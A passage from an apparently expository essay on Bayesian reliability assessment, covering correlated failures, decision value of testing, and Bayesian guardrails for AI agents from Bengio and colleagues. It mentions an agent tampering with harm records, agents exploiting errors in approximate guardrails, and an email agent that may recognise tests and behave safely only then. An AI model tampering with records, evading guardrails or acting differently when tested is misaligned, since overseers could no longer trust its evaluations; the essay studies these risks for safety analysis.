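Someone who hears "1%" from the first assessor and calculates a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs has mistaken her averaged prediction for the system's own failure rate. The opposite mistake is to hear "1%" from the second assessor and conclude that the system has a 99% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, when the chance is about 37%.

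### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Let q again be the system's failure probability and m the posterior mean of q, which is the predicted probability that the next run fails. Assume for now that runs are independent given q. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n and all fail with probability q^n.

For n of 2 or more, the graphs of both functions bend upwards between 0 and 1, so a straight line joining two points on either graph lies above the curve between them. With two candidates, the average of the function is a point on that line, directly above the function's value at m. The same holds for any number of candidates, by *Jensen's inequality*:

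$$E[(1-q)^n]\ge(1-m)^n \qquad\qquad E[q^n]\ge m^n$$

Here E is the posterior average. The first inequality means that the chance of no failures is at least (1 − m)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is at most 1 − (1 − m)^n. Applying the one-run figure m independently n times therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure and, by the second inequality, understates the chance that all n fail. It gives the right answers only if the assessor is certain of q.

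For two runs, both errors are equal to the posterior variance of q:

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=m^2+\mathrm{Var}(q)\qquad\Pr(\text{at least one fails})=2m-m^2-\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The mobile agent's two-move plan had the same gap, because reusing the one-run figure means using the plug-in model with q set to its posterior mean.

A one-run figure of 1% is compatible with any chance from 1% to 63% of at least one failure in 100 runs. The two assessors are at the ends of that range. A third assessor, who starts with a uniform prior and then sees 98 clean runs, is in between. Her predicted failure probability for the next run is 1/100, and her chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs is 100/199, or about 50%. Her probability that the next two runs both fail is 1 in 5,050, about twice the 1 in 10,000 she would get by multiplying. Her error from multiplying would be much smaller than the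 first assessor's, because 98 clean runs have ruled out most of the high failure rates.

Jensen's inequality settles the direction of the error only for "at least one" and "all", and for numbers in between the direction can change. In the comparison above, certainty of a 1% rate gives a 1.8% chance of at least four failures in 100 runs, which is higher than the first assessor's 1%, but a 0.3% chance of at least five, which is lower. An operator who can tolerate a few failures has to do the full calculation to find out whether the shortcut overstates or understates the risk.

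### The correct calculation, and how to spot the wrong one

The posterior predictive itself is not to blame. An assessor can compute one for the whole sequence of runs, and it already contains the dependence between them:

$$\bar p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i)\Big]\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

She multiplies within each candidate first and averages afterwards. The shortcut reverses the order, by averaging to get the one-run figure and then multiplying that figure by itself. (De Finetti's theorem gives the correct formula even to someone who never mentions candidates, if she treats an unlimited series of runs as exchangeable.)

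She can simulate this by drawing one candidate from the posterior, simulating all n runs with it, recording the result, and repeating with a new draw. If the program draws a new candidate for every run, it simulates a different system, like the website that picks a server at random for each request. She can also work through the runs one at a time, as long as she updates the posterior after each. For the first assessor, the first run has a 0.99 chance of being clean, and each later run has a chance of 1 if the earlier runs were clean, so the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.99.

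The error is fairly easy to find in somebody else's work. In a formula, it can appear as an averaged probability raised to a power, or as a product of several averaged probabilities that come from the same data. In a program, it can appear as a line that draws the failure rate inside the loop over runs instead of outside it. If neither the formula nor the code is visible, a reader can check whether the prediction for the second run changes when the first one fails. If it doesn't, the calculation assumes that the failure rate is known. Another check is to give the calculation a posterior with 1% on "always fails" and 99% on "never fails". The chance of at least one failure in 100 runs should then be 1%.

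A lack of correlation in a test log can't justify the shortcut. If a system has a fixed failure rate q, its runs are independent, and an engineer will find no correlation between them beyond what chance produces. The runs are still dependent under the assessor's probabilities, because she learns something about q from each result, and therefore about every other run.

### Two copies of the same design

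Engineers often install two copies of a component so that the system keeps working if one fails. If both copies have the same unknown failure probability, the assessor who is certain of a 1% rate should give a probability of 1 in 10,000 that both fail. The assessor with 1% credence in "always fails" should give a probability of 1 in 100, the same as for a single copy, so by her beliefs the second copy adds no protection. If she multiplied 1% by 1%, she would underestimate the probability that both fail by a factor of 100.

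The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the *state-of-knowledge correlation* in its guidance on uncertainty, which credits a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan with describing it. It arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of similar pumps or valves from one pool of data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for all of them.

The NRC gives an example of a system with two valves in parallel, which fails only if both valves fail to open. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, and the mean of its square is 0.000006. Multiplying the means gives a joint failure probability of about 2.3 in a million, but the correct figure is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. The gap grows quickly with the number of copies. In the same data, the mean fourth power is 1.6 × 10^−9, so multiplying the means for four such valves in parallel would understate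 the chance of a joint failure by a factor of about 300.

The shortcut also distorts the other claim. If the analyst draws the two valves' failure probabilities separately, her distribution for the pair's failure probability is too narrow, with a variance about 50 times too small in this example. Any posterior mass she calculates from it, such as the probability that the pair meets some limit, will be wrong.

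Some combinations of failures can also disappear from the analysis. A model of a nuclear plant contains so many combinations that the software usually discards those below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If multiplication puts a pair of valve failures at half the cutoff but the true figure is 2.7 times higher, the software drops a combination it should have kept. The NRC's remedy is the simulation method described above, in which the program draws one failure rate on each pass and uses it for all the similar components.

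How much this matters depends on the system. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, reports that the correlation made very little difference to the overall risk in a significant number of plant studies, because many different kinds of failure contribute to the total and because analysts who use data from their own plant have fewer components that share an estimate. Neither reason applies to a system whose safety depends on several copies of one component.

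### A failure rate that falls by itself

Repeating the one-run figure also goes wrong over time. Suppose that a machine has a constant failure rate, which is either 0 or 0.5 per period, and that an assessor gives each possibility a probability of one half. As long as the machine keeps working, her prediction changes like this:

| Periods survived | Weight on the rate of 0.5 | Predicted failure rate for the next period |
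|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.056 |

The machine's true failure rate is 0 or 0.5 throughout. Only the assessor's belief changes, because a machine with a rate of 0.5 would probably have failed by now. If she applied the initial 0.25 to every period, she would give the machine a 5.6% chance of lasting ten periods, when the correct figure is slightly over 50%.

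*A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox* (Barlow, 1985) shows that this happens with any prior over a constant failure rate in continuous time. *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox* (Rodrigues and Wechsler, 1993) shows the same for separate periods, as in the table, where the predicted rate can only decrease.

The same arithmetic applies to a real population of machines with different failure rates. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 article, studies air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled data suggested a failure rate that fell with time, but when Proschan separated the airplanes, each had its own constant rate. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the pattern without Bayes' rule. The weak units tend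 to fail sooner, so the strong ones make up a growing share of the survivors. That share follows the same formula as the assessor's weight on "strong".

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many examples of this kind. Former convicts become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out of prison, but this doesn't show that any one of them is changing. There may be a reformed group and an incorrigible group, each with a constant rate. In one of the paper's graphs, each person's rate is constant, at 0.06 for 80% of the initial population and 0.01 for the rest. The observed rate still falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 periods.

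The observed rate can fall while some members of the population get worse, as Vaupel and Yashin also show. Suppose the bad machine wears out, so that its failure rate is 0.5 in the first period, 0.6 in the second and 0.7 in the third, while the good machine never fails. With equal initial weights, the predicted rates for a machine that is still working are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.117. The predicted rate falls each period even though the bad machine is getting worse and the good one isn't changing.

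An unused copy can help distinguish learning about a machine from improvement in the machine itself. If two machines are exact copies and share the same unknown rate, two clean periods on the first lower the predicted rate to 0.10 for both, including the unused one. If the first machine had improved by running, for instance because its parts had worn smooth, the unused copy would still have the higher rate of a new machine.

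Researchers have recently met the same problem with AI agents. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that this may be because they fail at a constant rate per minute of task length, measured by how long a human would take. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on.

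*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that these data can't show whether agents become more reliable during a task or whether some tasks are easier for them than others. An agent that could always do half of the projects and never the other half would have a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing both days'. Running the agent many times on the same task can separate the two explanations. Ord had noted in his first paper that averaging over different constant rates would make the overall rate appear to decline.

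### Other reasons why copies fail together

Copies can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the assessor's uncertainty. They may receive the same difficult input, or one may pass a mistake to another. A flood may disable both pumps. The NRC warns analysts not to confuse such *common-cause failures* with the state-of-knowledge correlation, and tells them to include both, since accounting for one doesn't account for the other.

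The difference shows in what happens when two copies of a model receive the same input or different ones:

| Belief about the model | Both copies fail, same input | Both copies fail, different inputs | One copy fails at least once on 100 different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% credence that it always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Certain that it fails on a particular 1% of inputs, every time | 1% | 0.01% | 63% |
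| Certain that it fails at random in 1% of runs | 0.01% | 0.01% | 63% |

Each row calls for a different remedy. In the first row, testing resolves the doubt, usually after one run. In the second, the assessor already knows the failure rate, so measuring it further won't help, but a second model with different weaknesses might. In the third, the second copy is already effective.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often AI agents fail together when one hands its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. For example, if at least one agent fails on 10% of missions, both fail on 9%. If the two agents are equally reliable, each fails on 9.5% of missions, and multiplying those rates, as if the failures were independent, would give a joint failure rate of only 0.9%.

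Their experiment covered 18,000 missions, far too many for uncertainty about the failure rates to explain a gap that large. Giving the second agent a different model made the two agents' failures less closely linked, so sharing a model was part of the cause. Using a different model from another vendor did not weaken the link significantly further. Some of the remaining link may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent could spoil the second agent's work.

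In another system, shared inputs were the main cause. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a program that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Errors at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30. To find out why, Li compared pairs of stages that used the same model with pairs that used different ones, and also shuffled the pairings. The results pointed to samples that were hard for both stages, rather than to the use of a shared model.

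Li also found that the design of a pipeline can by itself produce a correlation close to 1. If the first answer determines which labels the second stage can choose from, a wrong first answer gives the second stage the wrong list.

The direction of the error is the same for all these causes, as long as they make failures tend to occur together. Li proves that such dependence makes a chain of steps, which fails if any step fails, more reliable, and makes a set of backups, which fails only if all of them fail, less reliable. The direction doesn't determine the size of the error. If each of two copies fails on 1% of runs and the assessor knows nothing about how their failures are related, the chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 1%.

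Such limits soon become useless as components are added. If four agents in a chain each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum chance that all four succeed is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get better guarantees by also measuring how often agents succeed together. In their data from four-stage chains, adding four such measurements to the ten they already had raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%.

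Measuring joint failures directly accounts for shared inputs and communication without separating them, provided the copies work together in the test as they will in use. But the joint failure rate is also unknown and has a posterior. To predict what a pair of copies will do over many runs, the assessor has to average over that posterior in the same way, with one draw of the rate for the whole sequence.

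## Which quantity a decision needs

The posterior predictive is enough for a single choice whose value depends only on the outcome. A decision-maker needs more if she can learn something before committing, or if a rule sets a limit on the system itself.

### One choice, judged by its outcome

Suppose an operator is considering an action that is worth 3 units to her but might cause harm, which would cost her 100. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let u(a, x) be the value to her of taking action a and getting outcome x. She can calculate the expected utility under each candidate model, then average over her posterior:

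$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x p_\theta(x\mid a)\,u(a,x)=\sum_x \bar p(x\mid a)\,u(a,x)$$

The two sides are equal because u doesn't depend on θ, so she can average the predictions first. The right-hand side contains only the posterior predictive.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so she should act if the probability of harm is below 3/100, or 0.03. Her posterior probability is 0.95 for a candidate with a harm probability of 0.001 and 0.05 for one with a harm probability of 0.5. The posterior predictive probability of harm is therefore 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02595, and acting has an expected utility of 3 − 100 × 0.02595 = 0.405. A colleague who is certain that the harm probability is 0.02595 gets the same expected utility and should make the same choice.

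Because of arguments like this, some theorists think that probabilities of probabilities are dispensable. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that they offer no conceptual or computational advantage and that the marginals of a joint probability distribution can always replace them. Pearl goes further. He traces doubt about a probability to facts that could change it, and says that the model used to calculate the probability already contains the information about that doubt. In one of his examples, a model gives a football team an average chance of winning of 0.53, and also shows that learning three facts about the match could move that chance to anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

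Both objections are to a separate theory of higher-order probabilities. A joint distribution over models and outcomes contains the posterior, so neither objection is a reason to keep only the 0.53.

### When she can learn more

Pearl also discusses a medical case from Spiegelhalter. A patient has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is at the clinic. The specialist may want to ask many more questions before deciding anything. Afterwards, she might reasonably perform an endoscopy even if the probability is still 10%, because no further question would change it much.

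Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer questions. He points out that the specialist is no more confident in the 10% for this patient than for a cooperative one she hasn't questioned yet. But she has less reason to wait, because no answers are coming. The value of waiting therefore depends both on how uncertain she is about the patient's condition and on whether she can get evidence about it.

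The operator can calculate how much such evidence is worth. Suppose she can first try the action in a sandbox, where harm has no consequences but is exactly as likely as in real use. A clean trial roughly halves the weight of the dangerous candidate and brings the probability of harm to 0.014. A harmful trial raises it to 0.48, and she would then do nothing. The probability of a clean trial is 0.974, so the plan "try it once, and act only if the trial is clean" is worth 0.974 × (3 − 1.38), or about 1.58.

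| | Operator: 0.95 on 0.001, 0.05 on 0.5 | Colleague: certain of 0.02595 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting now | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Harm probability after a clean trial | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Harm probability after a harmful trial | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Value of a free trial followed by the best choice | 1.58 | 0.405 |
| Most that the trial is worth | 1.17 | 0 |

The trial is worthless to the colleague because no result would change his mind. For the operator, a second trial adds 0.58 and a third adds 0.29. At a price of 0.5 per trial, she should buy the second only if the first is clean, and she should not buy a third.

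A trial can also be worthwhile when acting at once has negative expected utility under the posterior predictive. If the action were worth 2 units instead of 3, that expected utility would be about −0.6, and both people would refuse to act at once. The colleague should drop the action, but the operator should ask for a trial, because trying the action once and going ahead if the result is clean is worth about 0.6 to her.

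Repeated use gives her information too. If she and her colleague must each commit in advance to using the action 100 times, the expected total is 40.5 for both, because expected values add. If she can stop after the first harm, her expected total rises to about 258. The dangerous candidate would usually cause harm within a few uses, for an average loss of 94, while the safe one would usually keep producing benefits. The same stopping rule would reduce her colleague's expected total to about 14, because he would be giving up a profitable action in response to bad luck.

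This is also why it matters whether a choice can be undone. A release that nobody can recall is worth 40.5 to the operator, and one she can withdraw after the first harm is worth 258, though the harm probability on the first use is 0.026 in both cases. If she has to decide now and will never learn anything more, the posterior predictive is enough even for an irreversible release, provided that it covers all the outcomes she cares about and not just the first run.

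A predictivist could do all these calculations without a posterior over models, but the single figure of 0.026 would not be enough for her either. She would need her joint probabilities for the trials and the later uses.

### A limit on the system itself

Some rules apply to the system whatever happens on a particular run. Suppose a regulator requires a harm rate of at most 0.01, and will measure the rate over many uses and fine the operator if it is higher. Part of her utility now depends directly on θ, so she can no longer calculate her expected utility from the posterior predictive alone. Her averaged harm probability, 0.026, is over the limit, but she has a 95% chance of complying. Her expected fine is therefore 5% of the full amount, whereas her colleague would be certain to pay all of it. A fine above 8.1 units would make a single use not worthwhile for her.

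Other decision-makers want assurance about performance before they start. Delage and Mannor (2010) observe in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because the designer estimated the model from data. They work with *Markov decision processes*, models in which each action determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* ρ(π, θ) is the average total reward it earns if θ is true, usually with later rewards counting for less.

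Their *percentile criterion* looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return y at a chosen level of confidence c:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\big(\rho(\pi,\theta)\ge y\mid D\big)\ge c$$

The probability here is the posterior probability of a system-level property, "this policy's average return is at least y". With c = 1 the criterion maximizes the worst-case return, and with c = 0.5 it maximizes the median. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*) say that values of c such as 0.95 are common in practice, and that the guaranteed return is useful in itself. If the guaranteed return is too low, the people in charge can collect more data or change their approach before deploying anything.

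The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Behzadian and colleagues instead build a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least c, and choose the policy that does best against the worst model in the set. The true return is then at least that worst-case figure with probability at least c. They found that the set's shape matters more than its volume, because the guarantee depends on how far the set extends in the directions that change the return. Adjusting the shape gave significantly better guarantees than earlier methods.

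The operator's single action shows a weakness of the criterion. The action's average return is 2.9 if the safe candidate is true and −47 if the dangerous one is. By this criterion she should act at 95% confidence, where the guaranteed return is 2.9, but not at 96%, where it is −47. The 95% guarantee also ignores how bad the other 5% is. If the dangerous candidate always caused harm, the predicted harm probability would be 0.051 and the expected utility would be negative, but the guarantee would still be 2.9. A percentile can therefore be less cautious than an average. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, an earlier version of the work by Delage and Mannor, presents the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the uncertain model, which seems fair.

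### Bounding harm under the true model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want to build a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. They want to limit the probability of harm under the true model, which nobody knows.

They illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which works if the majority agrees with the member who is right. Suppose 19 of 20 members put the probability of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.5. The average is 0.026, and if the dissenter is right, this understates the risk by a factor of about 19. A committee that went by its most worried member would never underestimate the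 risk, because the member who is right is on the committee.

Some theories are more plausible than others, and almost any action is harmful according to some far-fetched theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the posterior to decide which theories to take seriously. They prove two main results, each for a different kind of data. Below, θ* is the true theory and h(θ) is the probability of harm from the proposed action according to theory θ.

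**Proposition 3.3** requires four things. The candidates must form a list, possibly infinite, on which the true one appears. The true candidate must have a prior probability above zero. No two candidates may be identical, and the observations must be independent draws from the true distribution. The argument then runs as follows:

1. As data accumulate, the posterior weight of the true candidate tends to 1. After some number N of observations, it stays above the weight of every other candidate.
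2. The guardrail finds the candidate with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Call it θ̃, the cautious candidate.
3. After N observations, w(θ*)h(θ̃) ≥ w(θ̃)h(θ̃), because the true candidate has the most weight. And w(θ̃)h(θ̃) ≥ w(θ*)h(θ*), because θ̃ has the largest product.
4. Dividing by w(θ*) gives h(θ*) ≤ h(θ̃), so the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious candidate's.

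The true candidate needs only the largest weight, which can be well short of certainty. Suppose its weight is 0.4 and its harm probability is 0.05, while two other candidates each have a weight of 0.3 and predict no harm. The averaged harm probability is 0.02, which is under a limit of 0.03. The guardrail still correctly blocks the action, because the cautious candidate is the true one and its harm probability of 0.05 is over the limit. The result's weakness is that N depends on the unknown truth, so nobody can tell from the proposition whether they have enough data yet.

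**Proposition 4.5** drops the requirement of independent observations, which rarely holds for an agent whose own actions affect what it sees. It still requires a list of candidates that includes the true one with a prior probability π(θ*) above zero. Its proof begins with a limit on bad luck. Misleading data can push down the posterior weight of the truth, but they are unlikely to push it down far:

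$$\Pr\big(w_t(\theta^*)<\delta\,\pi(\theta^*)\text{ at some time }t\big)\le\delta$$

Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true candidate's posterior weight. When the data come from that candidate, the price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the stock. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the true candidate's weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior value.

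The guardrail then ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The combined weight can't exceed 1, so every candidate with a weight of at least α is kept. If α is below δ × π(θ*), the true candidate is therefore kept at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is kept, the highest harm probability among the kept candidates is at least as high as the true harm probability. The guardrail blocks the action if that highest probability is over the limit.

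With the operator's posterior and her limit of 0.03, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Harm probability compared with 0.03 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.026 | Allow |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.5 | Reject |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.04 | 0.5 | Reject |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.1 | 0.001 | Allow |

For Proposition 3.3, the products are 0.00095 for the safe candidate and 0.025 for the dangerous one, so the cautious choice is the dangerous candidate. For Proposition 4.5, the dangerous candidate's weight is 0.05 and the combined weight is 1, so it is kept when α is 0.04 and dropped when α is 0.1.

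A large α makes the rule less cautious than averaging. If the limit were 0.02, the posterior predictive would reject the action, but the rule with α = 0.1 would still allow it. Even with a small α, the guarantee is weak if the true candidate had a low prior probability. At α = 0.04, the proposition guarantees the bound with 95% probability only if that prior is above 0.8. With a prior of 0.05, the guaranteed probability is 20%. These percentages describe how often the bound would hold across the data sequences the true candidate could produce, and are not posterior probabilities.

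### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten binary features. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined which features added to the reward, and each reward also included random noise. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely, updated after every reward, and favoured actions it expected to give high rewards.

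If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent was therefore seeking the same high rewards that caused the harm, as when the pursuit of profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail rejected every action. Each of the four guardrails ran for 10,000 episodes at several limits on the harm probability. One guardrail had an unfair advantage because it used the true string.

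| Guardrail | Results |
|---|---|
| True harm probability (cheating) | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | No deaths at strict limits; frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Rejected almost every action, even at looser limits; few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
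| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Rarely rejected anything; frequent deaths |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

The cheating guardrail's deaths at a threshold of 0.1 come from risk accumulating over the episode, not from uncertainty about the model. A 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of an explosion, so limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the risk of the whole episode low.

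Proposition 4.5 behaved reasonably only at values of α too large to give a useful guarantee. Each string had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and above roughly 0.001 the proposition guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the bound still held far more often than guaranteed. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, Bengio and colleagues found that a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

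The set-up also favoured the posterior predictive, because the hidden string came from the agent's own prior, as the true failure chances did in Belzner and Gabor's grid-world test. The experiment is good evidence that averaging works tolerably when the prior is right, and that a guardrail with a strong guarantee can be too timid to use. It doesn't test what happens when the prior gives too little weight to the truth, which is the situation the cautious rules are for. (Proposition 3.3 had a handicap of its own, since the observations were not independent and different strings could describe the same bandit.)

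### Average or worst case?

A defender of the average can say that anyone who wants more caution should put it in the utilities. If the harm has a utility of -200 instead of -100, the limit falls to 0.015, and the operator using the posterior predictive rejects the action. She still weighs the harm against the benefit. Under the cautious rule, she would reject the action even if its benefit were many times larger, unless somebody raised the limit.

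The cautious rule also depends on how the assessor divides up her candidates. Suppose she replaces the dangerous candidate with ten nearly identical ones, each with a weight of 0.005. With α = 0.04, all ten drop out and the guardrail allows the action, while the posterior predictive stays at 0.026. The proposition still holds, but each of the ten has a tenth of the prior probability, so the same guarantee now needs an α ten times smaller. How small α has to be depends on which candidate is true, which nobody knows.

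The case for the cautious rule is that stricter utilities help only if the weights are roughly right. If the dangerous candidate should have a weight of 0.5 but the prior gave it very little, the averaged harm probability may be low enough to stay under even a strict limit. The cautious rule doesn't need accurate weights, only a known minimum for the true candidate's prior. With such a minimum, the posterior predictive can give a similar guarantee, but only under a much stricter limit. The true candidate contributes w(θ*)h(θ*) to the average, so the true harm probability is at most the average divided by w(θ*). With δ = 0.05 and a prior of at least 0.05 on the truth, the operator would have to cut her limit on the averaged harm probability from 0.03 to 0.000075.

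Bengio and colleagues have another argument for keeping several candidates. Suppose one candidate predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions about the data, so no amount of data can separate them. Their predictions would differ if an agent tampered with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both candidates until the first failure. If the first candidate counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even if the second candidate has most of the weight.

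The first open problem they list is over-caution. However much data there is, some simple theory may fit it and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Finding the set of plausible candidates is also much harder than approximating the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate guardrail.

### Follow-up work

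The later work keeps the Bayesian approach but changes what the guardrail compares with its limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over theories, on the grounds that ignoring rival explanations makes predictions overconfident and so increases the risk of harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal into a predictor trained to approximate the averaged probabilities themselves. Its guardrail predicts the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, rather than searching for a cautious candidate. It blocks the release if the difference is too large.

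The guardrail measures this difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.026 adds about 3.3 to the log-odds, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.525 adds only 0.1. The rule is therefore much stricter about adding 2.5 percentage points to a very small risk than to a large one. An operator who only wants to minimize expected harm would treat the two increases alike.

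The 2026 paper also sets one limit for each answer and another for the whole period of deployment, which addresses the problem that the bandit's 93% illustrates. Its main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm across many questions in a coordinated way that lets the guarded system exceed the overall limit.

That overall limit applies to harm as measured under the posterior, and the paper states that its safety claims are relative to the posterior, not to the true distribution. The theorems do not establish whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Even if the one worried member of the committee is right, a predictor that reported the average of 0.026 would still count as honest by this standard. The 2024 bounds were meant to cover that case, but a guardrail based on them may reject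 nearly everything.

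## A worked assessment, from test results to reported sentences

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer its customers' emails. A reply that discloses one customer's personal data to another counts as a violation. The company requires a violation rate below 0.1% in real use and plans a pilot of 1,000 real emails. An assessor has run the agent on 300 made-up emails and found no violations.

The requirement is about real use, so her candidate models have to describe real use as well as tests. She lists three:

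- *Safe*: the agent never discloses data.
- *Leaky*: it discloses data in 1% of replies, both in tests and in real use.
- *Test-safe*: it never discloses data in tests, but does so in 20% of real replies.

Test-safe could be true because the made-up emails lack the long threads in which real customers' details get mixed together, or because the agent recognises tests and behaves differently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) notes more generally that clean tests may mislead because the test cases are too easy or the checking procedure misses some failures.

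Before testing, she gives the candidates weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which Bayes' rule updates as follows:

| Candidate | Prior weight | Probability of 300 clean tests | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90000 | 0.974 |
| Leaky | 0.08 | 0.99^300 = 0.0490 | 0.00392 | 0.004 |
| Test-safe | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02000 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.92392 | 1 |

Only safe has a real-use violation rate below 0.1%, so the posterior mass on meeting the requirement is 97.4%. For the next real reply, she averages the three real-use rates:

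$$\frac{0.90\times 0+0.00392\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.20}{0.92392}=0.00437$$

Her predictive probability of a violation is therefore 0.44%, more than four times the limit. The agent probably meets the requirement, but her averaged prediction does not.

For the pilot, she works out the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 replies under each candidate, and only then averages. The chance is 0 for safe, 0.99996 for leaky and practically 1 for test-safe:

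$$\frac{0.00392\times 0.99996+0.02\times 1}{0.92392}=0.0259$$

The pilot has a 2.6% chance of producing a violation. If she treated the averaged 0.44% as the agent's own rate, she would calculate that chance as 1 − 0.99563^1000, or nearly 99%.

The expected number of violations in the pilot is 4.4, and nearly all of that comes from a 2.2% chance of around 200 violations. The most likely number by far is zero, and four would be surprising.

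### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one thing about the original case:

| Case | Agent meets the limit | Violation in the next real reply | At least one in the next 1,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 300 clean tests | 97.4% | 0.44% | 2.6% |
| No tests yet | 90.0% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| 3,000 clean tests | 97.8% | 0.43% | 2.2% |
| Prior weights of 0.88 on safe and 0.04 on test-safe | 95.2% | 0.87% | 4.8% |
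| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | 97.4% | 0.44% | 2.6% |
| 300 clean tests, then 10 clean replies to real emails | 99.4% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

The 300 tests raised the posterior mass from 90.0% to 97.4% but barely changed the prediction for the next reply. They nearly ruled out leaky, which had contributed only a sixth of that prediction. The rest came from test-safe, whose contribution the tests did not reduce.

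More tests of the same kind can't reduce the weight of test-safe. A clean test has probability 1 under both safe and test-safe, so the odds between them stay at 0.90 to 0.02, or 45 to 1, however many tests the agent passes. The weight of test-safe rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because the weight that leaky loses is divided between safe and test-safe. So the posterior probability that the agent meets the requirement can't exceed 45/46, or 97.8%.

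Salako and Zhao find a similar ceiling for reactor protection software that may be free of faults. Let θ be the assessor's prior probability that the software is fault-free, φ her prior probability that successes tend to follow successes, and b the limit on the failure probability. In the worst case, her confidence approaches

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-b)\,\varphi}$$

as clean tests accumulate. With θ = 0.90, φ = 0.02 and b = 0.001 this is also 97.8%. Their worst-case rival differs from test-safe, since it either fails every run or passes every run, but clean tests can't separate it from perfect software either.

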